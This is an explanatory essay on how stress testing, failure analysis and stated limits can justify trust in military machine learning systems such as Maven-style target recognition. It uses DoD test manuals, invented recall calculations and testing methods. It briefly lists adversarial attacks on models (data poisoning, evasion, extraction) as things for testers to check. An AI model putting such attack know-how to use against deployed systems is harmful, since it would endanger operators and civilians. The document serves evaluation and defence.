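# Stress testing, failure analysis and stated limits as grounds for trusting military machine learning systems

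## Why some practitioners rest trust on testing

A machine learning system consists of software that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote, along with its sensors, displays and operators. Armed forces use such systems to identify vehicles in drone pictures, sort intelligence reports, and steer trucks and aircraft. Even the engineers who build a system can seldom fully explain why it produced a particular output, so an officer deciding whether to rely on that output needs some other basis for the decision.

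Many officers, test officials and defence researchers look to testing for a reason to trust military machine learning systems. They think testers should first run stress tests, deliberately worsening conditions to find where and how a system fails. Engineers then work out the cause, likelihood and consequences of each failure mode, or distinct way of failing. Commanders use stated limits, which are written restrictions on where, when, how or for what anyone may use the system, to confine it to the uses that the tests support. The resulting trust, which the Pentagon's test community calls justified confidence, should extend only as far as the evidence.

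Military machine learning systems have little in common beyond the way they learn. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, sort them by use and argue that a criticism of one kind will not always apply to another. Target recognition models detect weapons, soldiers and vehicles in sensor feeds. Decision support systems merge many feeds into one picture, nominate targets or rank courses of action. Palantir's MetaConstellation, for instance, combines satellite, radar and social media data and, according to the company, alerts users when the data meet conditions they have set. Other models directly control machines, such as weapons that lose their link to the operator on the last stretch of flight, drone swarms and autonomous trucks. Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021), in *Trusted Partners*, cite a RAND estimate that a convoy with soldiers only in the lead truck would put 37 percent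 fewer soldiers at risk. An analyst can recheck an image in which a model has marked a tank, but a truck's failure to brake takes effect before anyone can review it.

### How a model learns and how testers score it

Suppose developers want an image model that finds military vehicles in drone pictures. They start with a mathematical function that has many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and feed it thousands of pictures in which people have marked the vehicles. A training program repeatedly compares the model's output with those marks and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), computer vision models may have hundreds of millions of parameters, which generally have no straightforward interpretation in terms of the problem. An engineer can therefore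 read every parameter and still not know why the model mistook a haystack for a tank.

In supervised learning, a system learns from examples marked with the correct answers. A system that must make a sequence of choices in a changing environment can instead use reinforcement learning, in which developers reward progress towards a goal. Its choices are harder to score because no answer key lists the correct one at every step.

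The vehicle model does have an answer key. Testers set aside pictures that the model never saw in training and count its correct and incorrect answers on them. In an invented example, they use 2,000 pictures, 200 of which show a vehicle. The model flags 180 of those 200, so its recall, the share of real targets that it finds, is 90 percent. It also flags 90 of the 1,800 pictures without a vehicle, so its false alarm rate, the share of non-targets that it wrongly reports, is 5 percent. The model gives each picture a score, and the developers choose the score above which it raises an alert. Lowering that threshold usually makes the model find more vehicles but also raise more false alarms.

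Neither figure determines how often an alert is right, because that also depends on how common vehicles are. In the invented test, 180 of 270 alerts are real, or two in three. Suppose the drone instead flies over country where one picture in a hundred shows a vehicle. Out of 10,000 pictures, the same model at the same rates finds 90 of the 100 real vehicles and raises 495 false alarms, so only about 15 percent of its alerts are real.

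A distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use. The rarer vehicles are a mild case, since recall and the false alarm rate held steady. Snow may be worse. If every training picture came from summer, recall might drop to 55 percent in snow (another invented figure), and no summer test would have revealed the problem. Konaev and colleagues cite a real civilian example, the Uber self-driving car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. Investigators found that its software recognised pedestrians accurately in simulation but poorly handled people who behaved unexpectedly, such as those who jaywalked or walked beside a bicycle. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, treats it as certain that fielded models will encounter conditions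 absent from their training data and behave in unanticipated ways.

Testers therefore define an operating envelope, the set of conditions within which they have shown that a system works well enough. For the invented model, the envelope might be summer daylight, below 2,000 metres, with no heavy smoke. Its performance outside those conditions is unknown until someone tests it.

### The argument and its premises

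Set out in steps, the case for resting trust on testing runs as follows.

1. A commander cannot follow a learned model's reasoning in the time that the decision allows.
2. Commanders already rely on weapons and people whose inner workings they do not follow.
3. What justifies that reliance is a record of tests, a knowledge of faults and a set of rules for use.
4. Testers can test a learned model, find its faults and write rules for its use in the same way.

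Therefore a learned model can earn trust without an account of its reasoning, as far as the tests, known faults and rules reach.

The first premise, that operators have too little time to question a system's output, fits some systems better than others. An incoming drone leaves little time to decide, and *Probability Hacking and the Design of Trustworthy ML for Signal Processing* (2026), a paper on counter-drone systems, lists a limited decision window among the reasons for using machine learning at all. An analyst who reviews a list of proposed targets two days before a strike has time to ask questions, so the argument for relying on testing has to rest on the model's complexity instead.

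The best evidence for the second and third premises comes from aviation. The National Academies report that aircrews start by trusting a new aircraft because Air Force testers have earned that trust over some 70 years. Few of those pilots could work out from its circuits how a terrain-following radar behaves, but they know the standard sequence of flight tests. They receive explicit warnings about the edges of the performance envelope, study the critical failure modes and practise the response in simulators. When a fielded system fails, they expect the testers to find and fix the fault before it flies again.

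An aircraft is opaque to its pilot but fairly transparent to its designers, who can trace a fault to a part. A learned model is opaque even to its designers, so some defenders of trust based on testing prefer to compare it with living things. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, points out that people trust other people without seeing into their minds, and that soldiers work with dogs that nobody can fully predict. A dog handler relies on long familiarity with the animal, having seen it fail and learned to sense when it is likely to fail again. Wood wants the future operators of a military system to be present during its training and to actively try to trick or "break" it. He also concedes that the comparison is imperfect. A dog errs from fear or frenzy in a particular moment, while a model's mistake may point to a defect in its data, in which case the mistake will recur wherever the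 data mislead it.

The fourth premise is the contested one, and the institutions that favour testing do not yet claim to have established it. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office says in *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* (2024) that its assurance mission is to provide "justified confidence" to warfighters, commanders, regulators and taxpayers, among others. The National Security Commission on AI had already used the phrase in its 2021 final report. As quoted by the National Academies, that report called for "an entirely new type" of testing because traditional testing is inefficient at providing the needed assurances. In *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems*, a briefing for the Pentagon's developmental test office, Pomales and Charnetzki (2025) want testers to stop treating a test as a single event and to work from the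 start of a system's life.

Justified confidence also changes what the third premise means. The National Academies observe that crews tend to see trust in hardware as a yes-or-no matter. Their confidence in a learned model would instead rise or fall over time, and confidence in it for an easy task would not settle whether to trust it with a dangerous one. *Probability Hacking and the Design of Trustworthy ML for Signal Processing* says that a commander must be able to trust a model's outputs "blindly", a much higher standard that no test could justify. The same paper gives a reason against blind trust, since developers who adjust their performance metrics until the results look good end up with accuracy figures that nobody should trust.

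### Whether trust needs an explanation

The main rival view is that people should not trust a system whose reasons they cannot understand. Konaev and colleagues wrote in 2021 that there was close to a consensus that people need to know how a machine works and why it reaches its conclusions if they are to match their trust to its real abilities. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ran a programme called Explainable Artificial Intelligence on that basis. It sought models that are easier to explain and interfaces that convey the explanations, and it studied the psychology of effective explanations.

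A test record describes a model's average performance on past pictures, but the operator has to judge one new picture. Suppose a vehicle-detection model has learned to respond to fresh tyre tracks because they appeared with most vehicles in its training pictures. It would score well on any test drawn from the same collection but miss a column of vehicles parked on asphalt. A display that highlights the parts of the picture behind each alert might reveal this reliance on tracks before anyone thought to test the model on asphalt. Opacity can also lead operators to trust a model too much. Konaev and colleagues cite studies in which operators who found it harder to distinguish the factors behind a machine's decision became more likely to accept it without question.

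Explanations can also improve people's understanding. Konaev and colleagues report a series of simulations for the Department of Defense in which participants worked with a robotic mule that accompanied a squad of soldiers. Participants understood the situation and the robot best when it displayed its intent, its logic and the likely outcome. In JED's *Speed Alone Won't Bridge the AI Trust Gap* (2025), a trade-press article, a researcher named Druce discusses a model whose decision proved critical to victory, though no expert understood it. Without the reasoning, he says, "it's kind of hard to trust". His RELAX program fits explanations to the user, because a generalist and an AI specialist need different information.

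In *Alien Oracles* (2025), Andrew Hill and Dustin Blair say they think this hope is misplaced for advanced systems. Hill teaches management at the US Army War College, and Blair is an Army officer who heads the fires section at US Army Cyber Command. They expect future systems to propose strategies that surpass human ones in some complex domains, and think that the more original a strategy is, the less a commander will understand it at first. Their main example is Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Go masters thought the move was a mistake, but it turned out to be pivotal.

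Hill and Blair therefore object to relying on explanations. A system asked to justify such a move may produce a plausible story that bears little resemblance to the computation behind the move. They compare this to telling a child that Santa Claus brought the presents. They argue that checking the story against the computation is very hard and often impossible, and that nobody would have time to do it under fire. They cite a 2024 Carnegie Endowment simulation of a Taiwan crisis in which leaders slowed their decisions by questioning the system's logic. They would instead base trust on results, including agreement among several independently developed models.

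The objection to explanations is stronger than the proposal to replace them. False but reassuring explanations are a real danger, and some evidence suggests that existing tools do not rule them out. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025), a conceptual paper, sets out two formal criteria of robustness for explanations and cites existing studies that fail one or the other. It leaves open how far meeting the criteria would indicate that an explanation is correct. The Carnegie result shows only that questions take time, and some of those questions may have been worth the delay.

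Results are also hard to obtain for the systems Hill and Blair have in mind. AlphaGo could play any number of games, each with a final score, but a campaign plan is carried out only once. In *From Reliability to Fit*, Pfaff (2026) argues that trust based on measured reliability suits a model that identifies enemy vehicles, because someone can in principle verify the identification and retrain the model if it was wrong. It suits a plan or a forecast of enemy intent much less well, since a failed plan may have been the best one available and a successful plan may have rested on a spurious correlation. Pfaff would judge the whole team of people and machines by how well it adapts over repeated decisions. This seriously limits the argument from testing, which still covers target recognition and most descriptions of the current situation but excludes much of the newer planning software.

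Wood argues that trust does not require transparency. When an opaque system works as intended across a great many test conditions, the results show that it is capable and, as the conditions multiply, that it is reliable. He adds that an explanation helps only users who already trust it, and that a wrong one may damage trust more than no explanation would, because it implies an ability the system lacks. But he thinks explanations can help a handler who already knows the system well to audit its processes and foresee its mistakes, though they can also lead that handler to ignore a sound instinct. He leaves it to experiments on real teams, with and without explanations, to determine whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

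Testing has some priority over explanation as a ground for trust, though it is not the only ground. An explanation is one more output of the system, so somebody has to test whether it is true and whether operators make better decisions with it than without it. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) reaches a similar practical position. It says that since full explainability may be out of reach, a readiness assessment should weigh the risk created by a model's opacity and ask whether anyone has done the stress testing. The National Academies still want a trustworthy system to be "appropriately explainable".

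### Three definitions of trust

A test can only show that a system meets some standard, and people in the same defence ministry hold different standards. Plummer (2025) distinguishes three such standards in *Warfighters, Not Engineers, Decide What AI Can Be Trusted*. Morgan Plummer is a former Army officer and Pentagon official who now works for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

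Plummer writes that engineers and programme managers define trust as technical assurance. They want systems that resist tampering, such as the poisoning of training data, and would fund laboratory tests and independent verification. He expects this to produce secure systems that break in the field, or expensive ones that never reach it. Lawyers, political appointees and compliance officers ask for explainability, a human in the loop and systems that work with those of allies. He calls these goals important but suspects they do more to decide who is blamed than to win wars. Warfighters, in his account, trust systems that are reliable, easy to use and resilient on the battlefield, and they show that trust by adopting them.

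Plummer wants this last definition to govern and the other two to support it. He proposes that Congress require an operator trust assessment before an AI system enters production, that one official settle conflicts among the definitions, and that units get money and authority to test systems in the field. He gives no data for his predictions about where each definition leads, and adoption is a poor measure on its own. Soldiers may adopt a system because they trust it too much, so automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt, would look like successful adoption. His questions about a system are better than the measure: Does it work when communications are degraded? Does it reduce the operator's mental load? Can a unit connect it to its other systems without an engineering degree? Does it fail gracefully or catastrophically? Evaluators can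 answer the first and last with stress tests and the other two with trials involving real users.

Plummer does not address a difficulty in the legal definition. Traditionally, a state does not acquire a weapon that breaks the law applicable to it, so a commander can assume that whatever the army issues is lawful. The Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* asks whether an AI system is ruled out if a weapons reviewer finds it less than completely trustworthy and, if not, what that finding means for the commander who authorises a mission with it. Justified confidence comes in degrees, so this situation is likely to arise. The commander then receives a weapon with conditions on its use, and takes on part of the reviewer's burden by having to observe them.

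Even a perfect score covers only what the testers measured. Wood cites the researchers Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman's finding that trust, in everyday talk, covers four separate qualities: being capable, reliable, sincere and ethical. A system might very reliably locate enemy vehicles and guide weapons to them while taking no account of civilians nearby. The vehicle model's recall would be excellent whether or not civilians were present.

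### Where the comparison with ordinary weapons breaks down

Even if everyone agrees on the standard, the fourth premise still requires a learned model to fail in ways that testers can map, as they map the errors of an artillery shell.

Where a shell lands depends on factors such as wind, air density and propellant temperature. Over most of the shell's working range, the landing point shifts gradually with each, so gunners can estimate results for conditions between those tested. Suppose the average miss changes by at most 2 metres for each degree of propellant temperature. If testers fire at 10 and 20 degrees, the average miss at 15 degrees can differ from either tested value by no more than 10 metres. A few firings cover a whole range of temperatures because physics limits how fast the error can change.

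No such limit is readily available for a learned model. Konaev and colleagues describe an algorithm that mistook a picture of a turtle for a gun after researchers altered pixels in a way that no human eye could see. The two pictures were nearly identical by any ordinary measure, but a correct answer on the first did not guarantee a correct answer on the second. The Department of Defense guidebook lists sensitivity to small changes in input among the reasons why comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. It warns that such factors undermine test teams' ability to generalise from particular tests. It recommends adding formal methods, which use mathematical proof, and for some models these might supply part of the missing limit.

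The contrast is less stark for averages than for single pictures. Recall over thousands of pictures may well decline gradually as haze thickens, even while the answer on one particular picture flips back and forth. Testers can then interpolate between haze levels, much as gunners do between temperatures. But many of the conditions that matter have no scale. There is no halfway point between a bare tank and a tank under a new type of camouflage net, and a good result on one is weak evidence about the other. Ordinary weapons also fail suddenly, as when a fuze does not work, but those failures tend to affect one round at a time, so a gunner can fire another. If one drone misses a tank because of the new net, a hundred others carrying the same model will tend to miss it too.

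Finally, an enemy can adapt to a learned model's weaknesses, unlike the wind that artillery firing tables account for. An enemy who learns that the model fails on netted vehicles will buy nets, and the failures will then be far more common in use than they were in the test. Testers therefore have to search for the conditions under which the model breaks, rather than only spacing their trials evenly and estimating the results in between.

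## How to stress test a military machine learning system

Before running the vehicle model from the invented example, the test team writes down the conditions in which soldiers will use it. The team collects pictures that show those conditions and that the developers have never seen, measures how well the model does on average, and looks for the conditions in which it does worst. The team then repeats the work with the model installed in the drone, and then with real analysts at the screen, in bad weather and with a poor radio link.

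### Conditions and test data

The list for the vehicle model would cover season, weather, light, altitude, camera angle, terrain, the types of vehicle and whatever the enemy does to hide them. It should also cover the equipment, because a dirty camera lens or new hardware can make a learned component less effective, according to the Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook. Officers who have flown the mission can supply much of the list, but an opaque model may depend on features of a picture that no officer would think to mention. Testers therefore also ask for the developers' data cards, short documents that record the source of the training data, the reason for collecting it and its known gaps. If the card for the vehicle model showed 300 snow pictures among 40,000 (both figures invented), snow would go near the top of the list.

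Early trials can be far easier than the mission. C4ISRNET reports that in the first Scarlet Dragon experiment, in late 2020, soldiers and Marines used commercial satellite imagery and an algorithm to find an inflatable tank in the open at Fort Liberty, North Carolina. The system then passed the data to a Marine missile system. This was a sensible first test of whether data could travel from satellite to launcher, but it gives almost no idea of how well the algorithm would find a real tank parked under trees.

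The rules for the test pictures themselves are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational tests of systems that learn from labelled examples and for now excludes generative AI. It divides the data into four sets:

- Developers fit the model to the training set, which may contain real or synthetic pictures. Nobody may use it to judge operational performance.
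- The validation set comes from the same population as the training set. Developers use it to check how learning is going and to tune the settings that control the learning process.
- The test set, which may also come from that population, shows what the model can and cannot do once learning is complete. Developers and testers share it so that both score the model in the same way.
- The independent test set has no picture in common with the other three, and the testers do not share it with the developers.

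The last set is withheld because a developer can fit a model to pictures without ever training on them. If a developer builds 30 versions of the vehicle model and keeps whichever scores best on the shared test set, part of that version's lead will be luck with those particular pictures. The luck won't carry over to pictures the developer has never seen, so the score will tend to overstate how well the model performs.

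A shared test set can also have the same gaps as the training set, such as a lack of snow pictures. The manual therefore recommends that the independent set represent real operations, follow existing scenarios such as those used in defence planning, and allow for erroneous inputs. The set should include both pictures like those in training and new kinds of picture, to test whether the model still works under changed conditions. The manual suggests, as one possible measure of a good test, how much the test data differ from the training data.

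The operational test agency and a "trusted agent" appointed by the programme manager are responsible for keeping the independent set separate. The rule that the sets share no picture still allows them to share nearly identical scenes, because two frames taken a second apart in the same drone video count as different pictures. A careful team would withhold whole flights, and preferably whole places and seasons, from the developers.

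Snow pictures may be scarce, and the manual allows synthetic ones even in the independent set. Artificial snow painted over summer pictures might have the right colour but lack the tracks, shadows and half-buried wheels of a real winter scene. The manual suggests comparing real and synthetic pictures with principal components analysis, which finds the directions in which data varies most. A large difference suggests a fault in the synthetic pictures. Similar results are only mildly reassuring, because the model may rely on some finer detail that the comparison ignores.

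### What an average conceals

Suppose the testers now run the vehicle model on an independent set with 1,000 vehicles. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Weather | Vehicles in test | Vehicles found | Recall | Share of test | Share in winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 800 | 736 | 92% | 80% | 20% |
| Haze | 150 | 120 | 80% | 15% | 30% |
| Snow | 50 | 24 | 48% | 5% | 50% |
| All | 1,000 | 880 | 88% | 100% | 100% |

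The overall recall of 88 percent is correct for a place where four in five vehicles appear in clear weather. In a winter campaign with the mix in the last column, the same model's expected recall is 0.2 × 92 + 0.3 × 80 + 0.5 × 48, or about 66 percent. The original test contained so little snow that missing more than half the vehicles in snow barely lowered overall recall.

A commander who receives recall for each kind of weather can redo this calculation for any season. The calculation assumes that haze in the field resembles haze in the test. The snow figure is much less certain than the one for clear weather because it is based on only 50 vehicles. The calculation also covers only missed vehicles. In snow, the system might also mistake boulders for vehicles, and the testers would need to count those false alarms separately.

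Averages can also lead a buyer to pick the wrong model. Suppose a rival model finds 85 percent of vehicles in clear weather, 82 percent in haze and 70 percent in snow (again, invented figures). It scores about 84 percent on the original test, four points below the first model, but about 77 percent in the winter mix, ten points above it. A contract that pays for the overall score on the original test would reward the developer for delivering the model that does worse in winter. The guidebook describes training methods that accept a lower average to improve the worst case, but developers cannot know by themselves how much average performance a commander would give up.

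The choice of performance measure causes similar problems. The guidebook describes a hypothetical chemical agent detector whose makers earn a bonus for catching attacks. They train it with a heavy penalty for missed attacks, so it raises more false alarms and may become unusable. Accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, can be an even worse measure, since a model that always predicts no terrorist attack would be right almost every time. Developers often combine recall, the share of real attacks caught, and precision, the share of alerts that are real, into a single number called the F1 score. This score treats the two as equally important, but few commanders would. Testers therefore need to know what the developers were trying to maximise and ask the eventual users whether they want the same thing.

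### The Maven figures

The best-known public accuracy figures for a military image model concern Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to find objects in drone footage and later extended to satellite pictures. The figures come from a Bloomberg report that other publications have summarised. According to the Kyiv Independent article *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields* (York, 2024), soldiers could correctly identify a tank 84 percent of the time, while Maven's accuracy was closer to 60 percent and fell to 30 percent in snow.

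*U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, DeepLearning.AI's summary of the same report, repeats the 60 and 84 percent figures but applies them to objects in general. It attributes the higher figure to human analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps and gives no figure for snow. It also says that Maven was trained mostly on data from deserts and had a lower success rate elsewhere. A poor result in snow is therefore plausible, but the summary doesn't confirm the 30 percent figure, which should count as second-hand.

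Even the 60 percent is hard to interpret. Neither summary gives the number of pictures or the mix of conditions, or makes clear whether the soldiers and the software looked at the same pictures. "Identify" could mean finding a tank in a wide landscape or naming a vehicle that someone has already found. The comparison suggests that Maven was then well behind trained people, but nobody could use it to predict results on a particular mission.

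Two accounts of Maven's first months differ on its accuracy, but both could be true. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, citing Defense One, puts the algorithm's accuracy at about 80 percent a week after combat trials began. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on the project, reports that early detections were wrong more than half the time. If the 80 percent counts every answer, including the times the algorithm correctly detected nothing, most of its alerts could still have been false. Similarly, the system in the earlier invented example had 90 percent recall, but only 15 percent of its alerts were right.

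Newer public measurements are hard to find. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) took over Maven's imagery work in January 2023. On an undated web page, *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, NGA credits the programme with improving its models to "meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance", but gives no figures or conditions. Kraus's July 2026 review has no newer accuracy figure either.

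MeriTalk reports that Maven has more than 20,000 active users, four times as many as in March 2024. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) reports that every US combatant command used it by September 2026. DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation* (2024) describes a pilot programme with which NGA has begun to standardise how it assesses image models. The agency may well have good test results that it keeps secret. The 2024 figures are too old to show how Maven performs now, and a claim that it matches human performance, with no conditions stated, could hide a weakness in snow as easily as the 88 percent figure did.

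### Between the test points

No team can test every combination of conditions on its list, so test engineers usually run designed experiments. They pick a limited number of combinations spread across the range, measure performance at each, fit a curve to the results and use it to estimate performance in between. They estimate the margin of error from the scatter of the measurements around the curve.

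Interpolating between test results can fail, as in this invented example. Testers fly the vehicle model at 500, 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 metres and find recall of 93, 92, 90 and 89 percent. A straight line fitted to these results gives 91 percent at 1,250 metres. Every measurement lies within half a point of the line, so the team promises recall between 90 and 92 percent at that height. But the drone's software shrinks each picture before the model receives it, and between 1,200 and 1,300 metres the vehicles in the shrunken pictures are a size that was rare in training. Recall there is only 61 percent. Above 1,300 metres the camera zooms in and recall recovers. The team's margin of error misses the drop because it is based on four measurements taken outside that range.

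According to the Department of Defense's guidebook, designed experiments assume that performance changes continuously and that the scatter at the tested points limits the error in estimates between those points. Learned models do not always meet these assumptions. The department concludes that designed experiments tend to overestimate how predictable such systems are, and that they fail to identify the worst behaviour.

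Physical systems also change suddenly, but engineers usually know where to look. They know from physics that an aircraft's behaviour can change sharply near the speed of sound, and from research on people that conversation by radio suffers badly once the delay approaches 200 milliseconds. For most learned models, no theory predicts where such changes will occur. A model may perform poorly in scattered parts of its operating range rather than mainly at the edges, which also makes its weaknesses hard to describe briefly to an operator.

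The Department still thinks designed experiments may work for measuring average performance. In the altitude example, if a drone spends equal time at every height from 500 to 2,000 metres, a dip 100 metres wide and 30 points deep lowers its average recall by only 2 points. But a crew ordered to patrol at 1,250 metres, inside the dip, loses the full 30. Because a test can estimate the average fairly well and still provide almost no information about that crew's mission, the guidebook calls for a separate search for the worst cases.

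### Searching for failures

The simplest search is a perturbation sweep. Testers take pictures that the model gets right, worsen them one step at a time with more haze, blur or noise, and record when the answers change. For the vehicle model, they could start with the 736 vehicles it found in clear weather and add artificial haze in ten steps. They would learn roughly how much haze it takes to make the model fail and which pictures it gets wrong after only a tiny change. A fine enough sweep across picture sizes would also have revealed the altitude problem.

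A sweep covers only the conditions the testers thought to vary, usually one at a time. It starts from existing pictures, so it can't add types of vehicle missing from them. Artificial haze may also differ from real haze. The team can check this against the 150 vehicles it photographed in real haze, of which the model found 80 percent. If the model finds 95 percent in artificial haze of the same density, the sweep overstates its performance in haze.

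Combinatorial testing looks for failures that occur only when certain conditions combine, such as low sun and a steep camera angle. Suppose testers list five factors with four settings each, which makes 1,024 combinations. A well-chosen set of 16 combinations includes every possible pair of settings at least once. Those 16 cover only 160 of the 640 possible triples, however, so a failure that needs low sun, a steep angle and wet ground has a three in four chance of being missed. Covering all the triples takes more tests. Testers also need a batch of pictures for each combination, because a brittle model can still get a single picture right. The method does not test any factor left off the list.

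Fuzz testing feeds the system random and unexpected inputs. For the drone, these might be half-transmitted frames, corrupted files or wrong time stamps. Testers watch for crashes, frozen displays and high-confidence alerts on empty pictures. The method takes little effort and is good at exposing programming mistakes, but it is poor at finding tactical weaknesses because random noise hardly ever produces a believable picture of a tank under a camouflage net. Crashes are also easy to detect automatically, while recognising a missed tank requires knowing that the tank was there.

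Differential testing helps testers find errors when they have few pictures with known answers. They run two similar models on the same pictures and treat disagreement as a sign that at least one is wrong. With 100,000 unlabelled frames, people need to inspect only those on which the models disagree. Testers can also compare the full model with the compressed version that fits on the drone's small computer. According to the Department of Defense manual, evaluators should consider the effects of such compression.

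Differential testing cannot find an error that both models make. Two models trained on summer pictures may miss the same vehicles in snow and therefore agree. This problem also weakens Hill and Blair's proposal to base trust partly on agreement among independently developed models, because companies that write different software may still buy their pictures from the same satellite operator.

In red teaming, testers try to make the system fail and use each result to choose the next attempt. If the model misses a vehicle half in shadow, they try deeper shadow, then shadow with haze. Automated tools can run the same kind of search through thousands of simulated scenes. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists related methods, including automated searches for outliers and for the boundaries at which behaviour changes. Of all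 these methods, a search guided by earlier results is the most likely to find a rare and serious failure, because it concentrates on conditions where the system has already had trouble.

A red team's results cannot give a failure rate. If 40 of its 100 attempts produce failures, those failures are real, but the model may meet such conditions once a year or every morning. If the team finds no failures, the significance of that result depends heavily on its skill, time and tools. In a simulated search, the model may also fail because of a flaw in the simulator, so the testers should try to recreate the important failures with a real camera before anyone acts on them.

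Some red teams act as the enemy. The manual requires testers to include attacks on the learned parts of a system, and names four broad kinds. Poisoning means tampering with the data that developers use, and evasion means manipulating what the sensors receive so that the model gives a wrong answer. Interrogation means questioning the system to obtain information, and extraction means retrieving specific information from data. These tests show whether known forms of attack work against the system, but they cannot rule out that an enemy will invent a new one.

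Someone has to judge how much each failure found in a search matters. The guidebook notes that some of a model's worst behaviour occurs in conditions rarely met in real operations, where the risk may be tolerable. In other cases it occurs at the moment on which the mission depends. A condition's rarity in the test data is a poor guide to which case applies, particularly when an enemy can make the condition more common.

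### The full system and its users

So far the team has mostly tested the model by itself, on stored pictures. In the drone, the model shares a processor with other software and receives video that another program has compressed. The Department of Defense guidebook advises testers to finish testing the model alone before connecting it to the rest of the system in stages, with a test after each. If recall falls when the team adds the video link, the team can check that link first, whereas if it connects everything at once, a fall in recall could come from any of a dozen parts.

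Sometimes the government buys a finished product and has no right or means to query the model inside it. Testers can then only feed scenes to the whole system and observe its output. They can't run most perturbation sweeps, because those require controlling exactly what the model receives. The guidebook recommends using more simulation and designing the system tests around the known weaknesses of learned models, such as sensitivity to small changes and poor worst-case performance.

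Safety components need testing too. Some designs add a monitor that switches to a simpler, more dependable method when the learned model meets conditions it can't handle reliably. For the vehicle model, the monitor might recognise snow and send the pictures straight to an analyst. The team then has to establish whether the monitor recognises snow correctly, whether it switches in time, and whether the analyst can handle the extra pictures. In the invented winter mix, pictures of half of all vehicles would go to analysts, so a precaution that added little work in summer could overwhelm them in winter.

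Live trials cannot safely include every breakdown. According to the manual, testers should combine the live system with simulation to explore failures and degraded states, for instance by cutting a simulated data link while a crew works with a real display. They should also concentrate on how faithfully the simulation represents the system and its surroundings. This matters because a simulated link that fails cleanly is easier to handle than a real one that cuts in and out for ten minutes.

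Testing with real users reveals problems that testing on images alone cannot. Kraus recounts that when the Maven team first deployed its software with special operators in Somalia, the operators found it useless and disconnected it. With a contractor's help, they later found that it could sometimes help them by detecting people and vehicles. During one live raid, it spotted a person hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had all missed. A test of the algorithm alone would have given the same score when the operators disconnected the software and when they reconnected it.

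The choice of users matters as much as the choice of pictures. The guidebook, summarising advice from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, recommends representative soldiers for assessing training and warns against using engineers, contractors or hand-picked "golden" crews. Testers should check whether users know the system's limits and whether its displays remain understandable when the workload suddenly rises. The manual adds that evaluators should check whether users can predict what the system will do, including after it has left its operating envelope, and whether they notice unexpected behaviour soon enough to prevent harm. People who missed something seldom know they missed it, so testers should not rely on self-reports alone. The guidebook recommends additional measures of situational awareness.

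Scripted trials also miss the unplanned ways crews and machines affect one another. To catch these, the office recommends free play, in which the participants, including those acting as the enemy, choose their own moves. It says it knows of no ready-made measure for behaviour that emerges this way, so observers have to record what happens and follow it up.

A trial with users also needs a comparison group that works without the model. In an invented example, two similar groups of analysts search the same snow pictures, which contain 50 vehicles. The group without the model finds 35 and the group with it finds 31, perhaps because its members look mainly where the model has drawn a box. Only a trial with both groups could reveal this loss. From the model's own score of 24 out of 50, testers might infer that it was weak in snow, but not that it was making the analysts worse.

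After each discovery, the team adds a line to the list of conditions and returns to an earlier test. Each discovery also uses up test data, because once the testers give the developers the missed snow pictures to repair the model, those pictures are no longer independent. A good score on them afterwards may show only that the developers trained on them. The manual provides for the independent set to grow over time, which for the vehicle model means photographing more vehicles in the snow next winter.

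## How much a test result proves

The team needs more snow pictures for some claims than for others. Test pictures are only a sample of those the model will process, so some doubt always remains about how it will perform on the rest. Testers can calculate how much doubt remains if they make a few assumptions.

### Trials without a failure

The simplest case is a test with no failures. Suppose the vehicle model fails each trial with the same probability p. If the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the odds on any other, the probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ.

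Testers who want to rule out a failure rate of 1 percent or more ask how long the run must be before a model that bad would have less than a 5 percent chance of producing it. They need the smallest n for which 0.99ⁿ is below 0.05. Taking logarithms gives

n > ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = 298.1

so the test takes 299 trials. Replacing 0.99 with 0.999, to rule out a failure rate of 0.1 percent, raises the number to 2,995. A handy shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of failure-free trials, so 600 of them rule out a failure rate above about 0.5 percent.

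The 95 percent describes the method. A tester who always used this rule would pass at most one in twenty of the models whose failure rate was 1 percent or more. A model that passed does not necessarily have a 95 percent chance of a failure rate below 1 percent, because that chance also depends on how good such models usually are.

The rule rejects many good models. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5 percent, half the permitted rate, has only a 22 percent chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), a paper on testing AI systems, therefore accounts for the risks of both passing a bad system and rejecting a good one. With about 1,950 trials and up to 12 failures allowed, the good model would pass about four times in five, and a model that fails 1 percent of the time would pass less than one time in twenty. The team has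 to choose the plan beforehand. If it starts with 299 trials, sees a failure and continues until the results look better, the 95 percent confidence level no longer holds.

Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers*, use the same formula to plan tests of software that estimates whether shoppers are old enough to buy restricted goods. They set the software's threshold after the test, at a level that catches every under-age face, and acknowledge that this can make the software look more reliable than it is. Developers could likewise lower the vehicle model's threshold until it found all 299 vehicles. To support the claim, they would then have to keep that threshold and show that the model finds all of another 299 vehicles.

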